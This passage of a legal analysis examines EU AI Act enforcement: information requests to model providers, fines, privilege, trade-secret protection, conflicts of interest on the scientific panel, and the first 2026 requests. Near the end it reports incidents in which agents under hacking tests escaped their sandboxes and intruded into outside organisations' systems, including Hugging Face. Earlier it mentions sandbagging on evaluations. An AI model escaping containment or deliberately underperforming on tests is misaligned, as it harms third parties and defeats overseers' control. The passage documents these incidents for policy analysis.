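Lawyers can also answer on the provider's behalf. Under Article 91(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider remains "fully responsible" for any errors. If the Commission asks for all six cyber tests and an outside lawyer sends four, the Commission can fine the provider for an incomplete answer.

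### Fines for silence and for wrong answers

Under the current rules on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fines apply to panel requests as well as the Commission's own.

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion in the previous financial year, the maximum is €60 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum stays at €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be three-quarters of a year's turnover, though the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate. It must consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

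A provider that took reasonable care should not be fined for an honest mistake, since the Commission has to find intent or negligence. For example, a provider that explains how it estimated its training compute, and corrects the figure after finding an error, has a much better defence than one that gives a precise number without checking it.

The maximum fine for a wrong answer is the same as for breaking the Act's rules on models. The maximum is lower for wrong answers to national authorities about AI systems, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million under Article 99(5). A provider therefore can't count on a smaller maximum fine for a misleading answer than for the breach it hides.

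However, the Commission seems to have no power to charge a model provider for each day it fails to respond. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up until a company complies, but only in explaining how to set the amount, and it never authorises the Commission to impose them. The July 2026 rules mention them too, but an implementing regulation can't create a penalty that the Act lacks. Under the rules for AI systems, by contrast, the Office can charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

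A daily charge on the provider would help a rapporteur waiting for test transcripts much more than a fine, which the Commission can impose only after a formal procedure that could easily outlast her task. Fines may still deter refusals, and the Commission pursues companies it believes have failed to answer. Under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, it reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information and documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

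### Simple requests and binding decisions

EU law often distinguishes between two kinds of request. A company may ignore a *simple request*, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A *binding decision* obliges the company to answer. Competition law makes this distinction. So does Article 75a(3) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added for certain AI systems, but Article 91, which covers models, does not.

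| | Simple request about an AI system | Decision about an AI system | Request about a model under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can silence lead to a fine? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can silence lead to daily penalties? | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Which faulty answers must the letter warn about? | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
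| Must the letter mention the right to go to court? | No | Yes | No |

A request under Article 91 has most of the force of a decision, although the letter need not state that the provider can be fined for not replying or that it can go to court.

The AI Office's first letters to model providers, sent on 24 August 2026, added to the confusion. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but says the request was less simple than the title might suggest.

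The Office may have chosen the title because it wanted to start with the milder of the two familiar steps and keep a binding decision in reserve, or it may just have borrowed a standard heading. Either way, the title can't remove a duty that the Act imposes. Under Article 91(5), the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for a fine if it does not.

A provider that ignored a letter labelled a "simple request" could still argue that the Commission misled it, because in competition law a company may choose not to answer a simple request. The provider could then claim that its silence was neither intentional nor negligent. A large company with specialist lawyers would struggle to convince a court that it was unaware of Article 91, but a small foreign developer might succeed.

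The Commission could avoid the dispute by following an unanswered letter with a formal decision that states the duty to answer, the fine for not answering and the right to go to court. Article 91 neither mentions nor excludes decisions. For panel requests, the Commission would do well to use a decision from the start, because the rapporteur has a specific task to finish and gains nothing from a first letter that the provider might think it can ignore.

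### Grounds for objection

A provider can argue that the Act doesn't apply, for example because the model is still in internal testing. If the Act does apply, the provider can object to how the Commission framed the request, or claim that the law protects particular documents and answers.

#### An unclear purpose

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under Article 18, any "measure, decision or order" must state "the exact grounds on which it is based" (*Procedural rights of economic operators*, 2019). A request that a provider must answer is arguably such a measure. If so, a provider could challenge a letter that stated its purpose only as "supporting the scientific panel", as it could under the case law on competition requests.

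This right matters more for panel requests because the provider probably can't see the panel's reasons. Under the July 2026 rules, a provider's access to the Commission's file excludes the scientific panel's correspondence and internal documents. The provider has to judge from the letter alone whether the rapporteur needs thirty transcripts. The Commission should therefore summarize her reasoning in the letter, even if it leaves out details that would reveal what she suspects.

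Article 18 also generally entitles a company to at least ten working days to comment before an authority adopts a measure. A provider would have only a weak claim to this right before every request, because the Act lets the Office decide whether to hold a dialogue first, and Article 94 gives priority to the Act's more specific rules.

#### Too much information

A provider that considers a request excessive should say so before the deadline, item by item, and give figures. "This would take 40 engineers three weeks" is more persuasive than a general complaint about the burden. The Commission may accept a sample or delivery in stages. The provider should meanwhile send whatever it does not dispute. Objecting does not suspend the duty to answer, so the provider withholds the rest at its own risk.

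#### Legal privilege

Neither Article 91 nor the July 2026 rules mention *legal privilege*, the protection of confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. But in its 1982 AM&S judgment, the Court of Justice recognised it in competition investigations as part of a company's rights of defence. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, since a provider also risks a large fine.

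The protection is narrower than many American companies would expect. It covers only advice that is connected with the client's rights of defence and comes from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. The Court of Justice confirmed in its 2010 Akzo judgment that advice from a company's own lawyers is not covered. A memo from an in-house lawyer in San Francisco about whether a model poses systemic risk would probably not be protected, and neither would one from an outside firm with only American lawyers.

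Legal privilege is unlikely to keep test results from the panel. A provider can't protect an ordinary safety test by sending a copy to its lawyers. It would have a better case for a test it commissioned solely to get legal advice in its own defence, but the tests that providers run before every release serve other purposes too.

#### Self-incrimination

A company has only a limited right to remain silent. In its Orkem judgment of 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but not answers that would amount to admitting one. If applied to the AI Act, this rule would let the Commission ask which tests a provider ran before release and demand the results, but not ask why the provider had neglected its duty to assess systemic risks.

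This distinction allows most of a rapporteur's requests, since she wants records and technical explanations. But a provider might worry that her scientific questions will help the Commission build a case against it. Although the rapporteur must promise to use the material only for her stated purpose, Article 91 does not expressly stop the Commission from using the same answers to enforce the Act. She should therefore ask what happened in a test without asking whether it was lawful.

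#### Confidentiality

Confidentiality will probably be providers' most common objection, but it rarely justifies refusing to answer, because the Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive. The provider should mark the sensitive passages, explain what harm disclosure would do and propose precautions, such as reading them in a secure room. A confidentiality agreement with an outside tester is also unlikely to justify a refusal, because a private contract can't override a duty under EU law.

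### Going to court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul a measure that has binding legal effects on it. A company can challenge a competition decision that demands information, but not a simple request, which it is free to ignore. The company must apply within two months of notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance.

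A provider that challenges the Commission's request in court can also raise mistakes by the panel or the AI Office. For example, it could argue that too few panel members authorised the rapporteur.

A request under Article 91 probably qualifies for review, because the provider must answer it and silence can lead to a fine. However, the title "Simple request" suggests that it does not. If the provider sues at once, the court may dismiss the case because the request was not binding. If it waits until the Commission fines it, the court may rule that it should have challenged the request within the two months. A cautious provider would ask the Commission in writing whether it has to answer, and sue before the two months end if the Commission says yes or does not reply.

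Suing does not suspend the request. The provider has to ask the court's president for a suspension, as Meta did in its dispute over private documents, and show that the matter is urgent and that its case has some merit. It would have the best chance if the request required a disclosure it could not undo, such as handing over source code.

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, raised a similar worry when the Commission consulted on the July 2026 rules. It objected that providers could not contest the terms of access to their models before complying, and cited the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter, according to PPC Land (2026). The final rules contain no special procedure for doing so. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the Commission orders access by decision and a provider can ask the court to suspend that decision. It has more force for information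 requests, where the provider may not know whether the letter counts as a decision.

### Safeguards before a fine

The Commission can send information requests before it opens formal proceedings. Before it can impose a fine, it must tell the provider its *preliminary findings* (the breaches it believes it has found) and let the provider respond.

The provider has at least 21 days to submit written observations, up from 14 in the March 2026 draft (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The observations can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, so a provider accused of misleading the Commission about a complicated test has to explain it in writing.

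The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest without redactions, but they may not show it to the developer. This protects competitors whose documents are in the file, but the engineers who best understand the evidence may never see all of it.

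If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case if that decision relied on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a provider that gave a false answer may still be fined later.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, which probably includes a refusal to answer, the five years start only when the conduct ends. The period starts again whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a provider gives a misleading answer in March 2027 and the Commission opens proceedings in March 2030, the Commission has until March 2035 to impose a fine, and further steps could extend that to March 2037 at the latest.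 Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

The regulation lists four kinds of step that restart the period. An October 2026 draft for the separate regime on AI systems lists six, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

A panel request might not restart the five-year period. The rule covers steps the Commission takes "for the purpose of its investigation or proceedings" about conduct that can lead to a fine. A request that helps a rapporteur design a benchmark has no such purpose, so a provider could reasonably argue that the original period is still running. The Commission would have a better case if the rapporteur was examining a risk that the provider may have failed to assess.

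## How trade secrets are protected and how far they should limit access

Providers usually have to answer a panel request even if the answer contains trade secrets. How well those secrets are protected therefore depends mainly on who reads the documents and what readers may do with them. Strict rules govern both, and they let the AI Office withhold documents from the panel even after the provider has sent them.

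### Which information can be secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what a provider knows about its model fits this definition, but a method that specialists already know does not. *Transparent AI* (2023), a legal article on disclosure under the AI Act, points out that some technical details of AI do not qualify as trade secrets and that exceptions apply to those that do.

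A leak can damage the provider's business or help someone steal or misuse the model, but it doesn't always do both.

| Information | Commercial harm from a leak | Security harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Training data mix (the shares of code, books, web pages and so on) | High, because a rival could copy the result of costly experiments | Usually low |
| Architecture and training method | High | Moderate, if they help others build an equally dangerous model |
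| Security measures | Low | High, because a thief could plan around them |
| Unreleased test scores | Moderate, and mostly to the provider's reputation | Usually low |
| Unreleased test transcripts | Moderate | High, if they contain working attacks |

When a rapporteur has a strong need for information, the AI Office should accept more commercial risk than security risk. A provider can at least sue for compensation if it suffers commercial harm, but an attacker could use leaked information to harm anyone, and money may not repair that. The Office should also ask the provider which harm it fears, because the precautions differ. The main precaution for a training data mix is to keep it away from people with links to competitors, and for a description of security measures it is to use a well-protected computer.

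Poor test results are the hardest to classify. The directive's recitals count information as valuable if its disclosure would harm the holder's business interests, so a provider could claim that a failed safety test is a trade secret. But the harm would come from customers learning the truth about a product, not from a rival using the provider's know-how. Whether the result counts as a trade secret makes little difference to whether the panel's rules apply, since they also protect confidential business information, but it should affect how much weight the provider's claim gets.

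In its 2018 Baumeister judgment, which concerned a financial regulator's files, the Court of Justice held that business information normally stops being secret after five years. This rule is little help with AI, because the rapporteur wants to know about current models and a five-year-old training method is mostly of historical interest.

### Article 78 and professional secrecy

Article 78 of the Act sets the general confidentiality rule, which binds the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). That wording is broad enough to include panel members, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* similarly refers to "all parties involved". Article 68(4), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explicitly requires the panel's experts to keep the information they obtain confidential.

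Article 78(2) also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

A provider could cite the words "strictly necessary" to resist a panel request, but they add little to the conditions the rapporteur already has to meet. The duty to delete matters more, because if the Office deletes thirty test transcripts when the rapporteur finishes, nobody can later check her reading of them. She should therefore keep careful notes of her method within the Office's secure system.

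It is unclear whether experts have to delete their own copies. The European Commission's July 2026 rules expressly extend Article 78(2) to the experts it appoints to evaluate models, which suggests that the Commission did not think the duty already covered them. The panel's rules contain no such clause. The AI Office can easily avoid the problem by letting the rapporteur read documents only on the Office's own system.

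Under Article 78(5), the Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary and in line with international agreements, provided a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. A company worried about foreign governments might find this more troubling than disclosure to three experts.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes the older duty of *professional secrecy* on officials, other staff and members of committees, particularly for information about companies and their costs. The duty continues after they leave office. Article 13 of the panel's rules obliges the experts to comply with it, so a rapporteur whose term ends in 2028 still can't discuss what she read in 2027.

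The European Commission had each expert sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment. These mostly repeat duties the experts already have, but they make it hard for a member to claim that she did not know the rules. Article 13 also applies the Commission's security rules to EU classified information and to *sensitive non-classified information*, which needs protection but has no formal secrecy grade.

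Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include exposing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. A rapporteur who told a newspaper that a provider had hidden a serious danger might try to rely on this exception, but that would be risky because Article 13 has no matching exception. She can tell the AI Office without breaching confidentiality, and Article 78(4) preserves the Commission's ability to issue warnings.

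### Access for three people

Under Article 17 of the European Commission's rules for the panel, the rapporteur and contributors can read the provider's answer only through secure means and for a limited time. The rules set no standard period, but the rapporteur can ask for an extension if she gives good reasons.

Before seeing any information, the rapporteur must submit a promise to use it only for the stated purpose and a description of how she will keep it confidential. Article 17(3) requires these documents only from her, although recital 12 refers to the "requesting members", which includes the contributors. She would be wise to have the contributors sign too, because a leak by any of the three would matter equally to the provider.

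Article 10(1) makes the limit of three people stricter by forbidding experts to delegate their responsibilities. A professor can't, for example, hand the transcripts to her doctoral students, who might normally do much of this work. If the task requires a specialist in a field such as malware, the Commission has to appoint one as a contributor from the start. It can replace a contributor who can no longer do the work, but the rules provide for only two contributors.

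Time limits create a similar difficulty. Reading thirty transcripts may take a few days, but if the rapporteur finds something strange in them, she may need to run her own tests on the released model and then return to the transcripts. She should explain this in her description of safeguards and propose a period long enough to include the tests and a second reading.

### The second chance to refuse

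Article 17(4) lets the AI Office refuse access for security reasons, and the Office needs only grounds to assume "reasonably foreseeable risks". By the time it refuses, the provider may have spent weeks preparing an answer.

The threshold for refusal is low because anyone who reads a trade secret creates some foreseeable risk of revealing it. If the Office took the wording literally, it could justify almost any refusal. The sensible reading is that the Office may refuse only if the risk remaining after the rapporteur's safeguards is clearly greater than her task justifies. Article 17 does not say so, and it does not require the Office to let her improve her plan before it refuses.

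A late refusal is the worst outcome for nearly everyone. The rapporteur can't do her task, the provider has done the work for nothing, and the Commission holds a sensitive file that it requested for someone else. Article 78(2) arguably requires the Commission to delete the file if the panel's task was the only reason for obtaining it. If the Office instead kept the documents to look for breaches of the Act, the provider could object that the Commission had used the panel to get around the limits on its own requests. That objection would be weaker if the Commission could show that it needed the documents for a compliance check anyway.

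The Office can avoid most of this by checking the safeguards first. Article 17(3) requires the declaration and the description "before granting access", so the Office can ask for both during its two-week assessment. It could then refuse after the provider's answer only if something had changed, for example if the rapporteur had taken a job with a competitor, or if the answer was much more sensitive than expected. Even then, the Office should first offer a safer form of access, such as a supervised reading at its premises.

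### Penalties for a leak

Dismissal is the only penalty specified in the panel's rules. Article 13(4) lets the Commission take "all appropriate measures", but this does not create a fine, and the fines in Article 101 of the Act apply only to providers. Losing a part-time position would not deter an expert whose term was about to end.

An expert who leaks a company's secrets faces a more serious threat under national law. The Trade Secrets Directive requires member states to let a company sue anyone who reveals its secrets in breach of a duty of confidentiality. The company can ask a court to stop further disclosure and award damages. Some countries also treat such leaks as crimes. The directive does not harmonise criminal penalties, so the expert's legal risk depends partly on where she lives and works. A company may find it harder to pursue an expert outside the EU.

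A provider can also claim compensation from the EU if the Commission itself mishandles the information. The best-known precedent is the case of Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche who gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive conduct in 1973. The Commission later passed on documents that helped Roche identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for breaching its duty of confidentiality, but made Adams bear half the damage because he had also been careless.

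The Adams case gives the Commission a financial reason for caution. It also means that a company does not have to rely on recovering a large sum from an individual expert, such as a university lecturer. But compensation works badly for trade secrets because it is difficult to prove how much a rival gained from a leaked training method. Compensation also does nothing about an attack that a leak made possible.

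### Publishing advice based on secret evidence

Read literally, the exceptions in Article 12 of the panel's rules could justify withholding an entire opinion because of one secret sentence. The European Commission's call for experts points to a better approach. It relies on the EU's law on public access to documents, which requires institutions to release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

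The rapporteur can often state a useful conclusion without revealing the evidence. In the hacking example, suppose nine of the thirty failed attempts she reads are refusals. The model failed 88% of the hardest tasks, so it would have refused about 26% of the hardest tasks. If it could have solved every task it refused, its score would be about 38% instead of the published 12%. This is an upper estimate, because the model would probably have failed some of those tasks anyway. It also has a wide margin of error, because the sample is only thirty attempts. She could publish the estimate and both caveats without printing any attack code.

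The provider might reply that the share of refusals is confidential. Her duty of confidentiality under Article 13 probably extends to figures she calculates from secret documents, so she needs clearance for the number as well as the transcripts. If she can't get it, she could write that the published score "substantially understates" what the model can do. That is less useful, because readers can't tell whether she means 15% or 38%.

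A sensible procedure would give the AI Office the full opinion and the public a version from which the Secretariat has removed the trade secrets. The provider could check the public version before publication, but only to point out remaining secrets and within a short deadline. It should have no say over the conclusions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) similarly asked for a duty to publish summaries of the findings from the Commission's model evaluations, with trade secrets removed but enough detail to inform the public. The final regulation contains no such duty.

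Even with a good summary, readers and the other panel members have to trust three people whose evidence they can't see. It is therefore important to know whether any of the three has a stake in the result.

### Conflicts of interest on the panel

#### What Article 10 bars

Article 10(2) bars jobs and contracts with AI providers during an expert's term only if they "could affect" her independence. The Commission's call for experts barred them without this qualification.

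The qualification leaves room for argument, but without it the rule could exclude much of the field. The Act's definition of a provider covers more than technology companies. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss universities, released a large language model called Apertus in 2025, and a university that builds a chatbot for its students may also be a provider of an AI system. A flat ban would disqualify professors at these universities who had nothing to do with the projects. Because the qualification is meant to protect such professors, the Commission should apply it narrowly to people who earn money from a company that sells models.

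A more important gap concerns employers, because Article 10(2) refers to the expert's own job and contracts. If a testing organisation has a contract with OpenAI, the ban does not clearly apply to its staff, who have no contract with OpenAI themselves.

This matters because the panel includes people from such organisations. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has done research at METR. Both organisations have tested OpenAI's models. That background is a large part of why these members are useful, and it does not show that either has a conflict in any particular task. A tester's employer may or may not be paid, and it may have tested a different company's model from the one the panel is examining.

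An expert's employment can create two risks. She may go easy on a provider because her employer needs its goodwill to test the next model. She may also read one company's secret test methods while her employer works for a competitor. The second risk exists even if her advice is fair, and only keeping her away from the documents would remove it.

The AI Office already recognises this problem with the outside testers that providers use to meet their own duties. It is developing a system to score these testers on qualifications and independence, and it discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, such testers should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office could reasonably ask the same questions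 about a rapporteur's employer.

#### Declarations and what follows from them

The experts' published declarations must cover any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including those of a spouse, parents or children. Experts must update their declarations when their circumstances change.

The form covers more than the ban in Article 10. Besides investments and research support, it covers jobs, advisory work and unpaid posts over the previous five years. Shares must be listed if they are worth more than €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5% of the votes. Someone with €9,000 of shares in each of several AI companies would not have to list them under that question, although a final question covers anything else that could undermine their independence.

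A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject her or appoint her with restrictions, such as excluding her from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion or from a vote. An excluded member still counts among the 60, so a rapporteur who wants to request information needs the same 20 authorisations from a smaller group.

Public scrutiny of the experts' interests may get harder with time. Under its privacy notice, the Commission keeps the experts' personal data only for the panel's term and keeps their declarations of interests out of search engine results. A journalist who wants to know in 2029 who advised on a certain model, and what interests they had, may need copies of the declarations saved now.

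#### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

The main arguments about conflicts of interest came before the Commission chose the panel's members. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the ICCL argued that conflicts "cannot be managed" and that the Commission had to eliminate them. It cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024 in which a company successfully challenged a decision because an expert lacked objective impartiality. The ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it could put those with conflicts on the Advisory Forum instead.

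In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, took nearly the opposite view. He wanted panel members with direct experience of testing advanced models, and noted that the best researchers often have links to industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work. He thought these links need not be a problem if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

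Zenner is right that the panel needs expertise, because a panel without anyone who had tested a frontier model would struggle to judge a provider's tests. His answer works for debates among all 60 members, but it doesn't work for secret documents, which only three people read. If the rapporteur has a conflict, the 57 impartial colleagues who haven't seen the documents can't correct her. The ICCL's strict standard therefore makes most sense for rapporteurs and contributors, while the Commission can be more relaxed about ordinary members.

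Uuk's proposals for the experts who evaluate models come close to this compromise. He would bar current ties to any provider, including research funding and computing access as well as formal contracts. Until August 2028, people could move directly from a provider into an evaluation role, because so few others are qualified. After that, a conflict of interest involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude a candidate. For comparison, he cites the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the industry in the previous three years.

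He also proposed a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment. The panel has no such rule. A rapporteur could read a provider's training records in May, resign in June and work for its competitor in July. She would still be bound by professional secrecy, but she would remember which methods had failed. A one-year ban for rapporteurs and contributors would be a modest condition for access, although the Commission might have to pay them more to recruit them.

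Indirect funding can also create conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's panel has different rules, but its experts work in the same small field. Their declaration form asks about research support from any body "with an interest in the field", including non-profits. Experts should therefore list support from a foundation that invested in a model developer. A donor's shareholding is much weaker evidence of bias than a consulting contract, but a rapporteur who wants people to trust a conclusion they can't check should still disclose it.

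### The dispute over secrecy

#### What companies fear

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for withholding the model's size, its architecture, the computing power used and the composition of the training data. An adviser might need these details to classify a model.

Companies have some reason to fear that a regulator will fail to protect their secrets. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They obtained documents that BioNTech and Pfizer had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online the next month, and the agency found that someone had altered part of it in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

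That attack is good evidence that attackers target regulators' files, but we can learn little from it about whether experts leak them. The copy on the Commission's computers is a risk whether or not three panel members read it. A panel request increases that risk mainly by giving the Commission a copy it would not otherwise have. For documents the Commission already holds, such as a provider's Model Report, supervised reading by three people should add very little risk.

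A second fear is that access will discourage people from writing things down. An engineer who expects outsiders to read her test report may leave out her doubts or discuss them only in person, which would make the report less useful to both the company and the panel. The Act's documentation duties limit this effect, because a provider can't lawfully leave out the test results that the Act requires. These duties don't help with informal notes, early experiments and abandoned tests, where engineers often first admit that something went wrong. A rapporteur has good reason to ask for the required records first, and for informal notes only when the required records conflict or leave an important question open.

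#### What critics fear

The Maltese lawyer Gauci warns in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that companies could use trade secret claims to delay or block regulators, who would have to fight for access while the company merely asserted confidentiality. He wants the company to have 30 days to prove that disclosure would cause a specific harm.

He relies on the Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025. A credit scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person affected, claiming that its method was secret. The Court held that a trade secret could not justify a blanket refusal and that an authority or a court, not the company, had to weigh the interests. The second holding applies well to AI models. The rest of the ruling is less helpful to the panel, because it concerned a person's right to information about herself under data protection law, and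 a rapporteur has no comparable right.

Gauci's criticism also fits some parts of the Act better than others. A model provider can't use a trade secret to refuse a request under Article 91. His complaint that the Act fails to separate public from confidential disclosure is overstated too, since Article 53 gives authorities the full technical documentation and the public only a training summary. When a panel requests information, secrecy is more likely to stop the AI Office from sharing it with the rapporteur than to stop the provider from giving it to the Office. His proposal for secure facilities where technical experts can examine protected material would help with this.

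There is good evidence that developers publish less than they could. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed the questions, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while the lowest companies scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but other companies may still have good reason to keep some secrets. IBM does not compete at the frontier in the way OpenAI does, so it has less to lose from publishing a training method.

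Secrecy can also make outside tests less informative. Uuk quotes METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR reported "limited access to information about the model" that mattered for interpreting the results. METR also warned that its setup could not rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A panel with only public information would face at least the same limits.

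#### How far secrecy should limit access

The companies' strongest arguments for secrecy concern competitors and thieves, while the critics' strongest arguments for access concern regulators and the public. A rapporteur advises a regulator and has a duty of secrecy, so commercial sensitivity should usually only restrict how she reads a document and rarely prevent her from reading it. The best reasons for refusing her access altogether are a conflict of interest that nobody can remove, or a security danger that remains even under supervision. If she has such a conflict, the Commission should appoint another rapporteur instead of abandoning the task.

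The European Commission already has a method for testing secrecy claims. Under Article 9 of its July 2026 rules, it can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document or passage, supply a version without the secrets and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission can decide to disclose the information.

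These rules apply only in proceedings that may end in a fine. When the Commission acts for the panel, it could ask for the same explanations in its letter to the provider, though it could not impose the same consequence without changing its rules. A provider that marked every page "trade secret" would then have to explain why a table of failed safety tests deserved the same protection as its source code. The answers would also help the rapporteur prepare the public version of her advice, because she would know which passages she had to leave out and which the provider had no good reason to hide.

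## The first information requests of 2026 and the panel's part in them

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In the autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, but no formal request from the panel is public.

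### The incidents of July 2026

Both companies were testing how well their models could hack. The models were working as *agents*, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls, ran code on 41 machines in Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

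Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three escapes, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It blamed the escapes on a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. The company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and announced the incidents on 30 July. Anthropic counted four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

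The Commission heard about both companies' incidents before the public did. In a report carried by Euronext, officials said the companies had informed them privately and would send more information. They also said the Commission might "follow up more formally". It could not yet demand answers because Article 91 of the AI Act did not apply until 2 August.

### The letters of 24 August

The first letters did not focus on these incidents. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the questions two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know from some developers of the most advanced models:

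- how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal it;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received these questions in August.

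The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives "more than 30" as the total number of companies that received requests of either kind, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both figures can be right if most developers that received the safety questions also received the copyright ones.

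The copyright letters were easier to target because anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary. Outsiders cannot see most of a developer's defences against theft, so the Commission had to ask about them without knowing which developers had a problem.

According to Euractiv, if a company did not answer, the Commission could send a second request and impose a fine if that also went unanswered. This is more lenient than the Act, which appears to allow a fine after the first unanswered request. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as writing that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

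None of these accounts mentions any involvement of the panel, although its members had been in post since June.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel held its special meeting on loss of control with Virkkunen on Friday 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she said in her opening remarks that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The following Wednesday, she told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These are the subjects of the August letters. She again named no company.

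The press named the companies on the day of the Dublin speech. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already volunteered documents, and the AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient.

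It is harder to establish when the Office sent the requests about the incidents, but October is the best-supported date for the first ones. Faisal gives 14 October, but that is the date of the speech and of the Euronews report, so he may have given the date of the announcement instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report and dates the requests only to October. On 24 November Uuk summarised an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, which reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. This could have been a second round of questions in November, or it could have been the October request, which covered much the same subjects.

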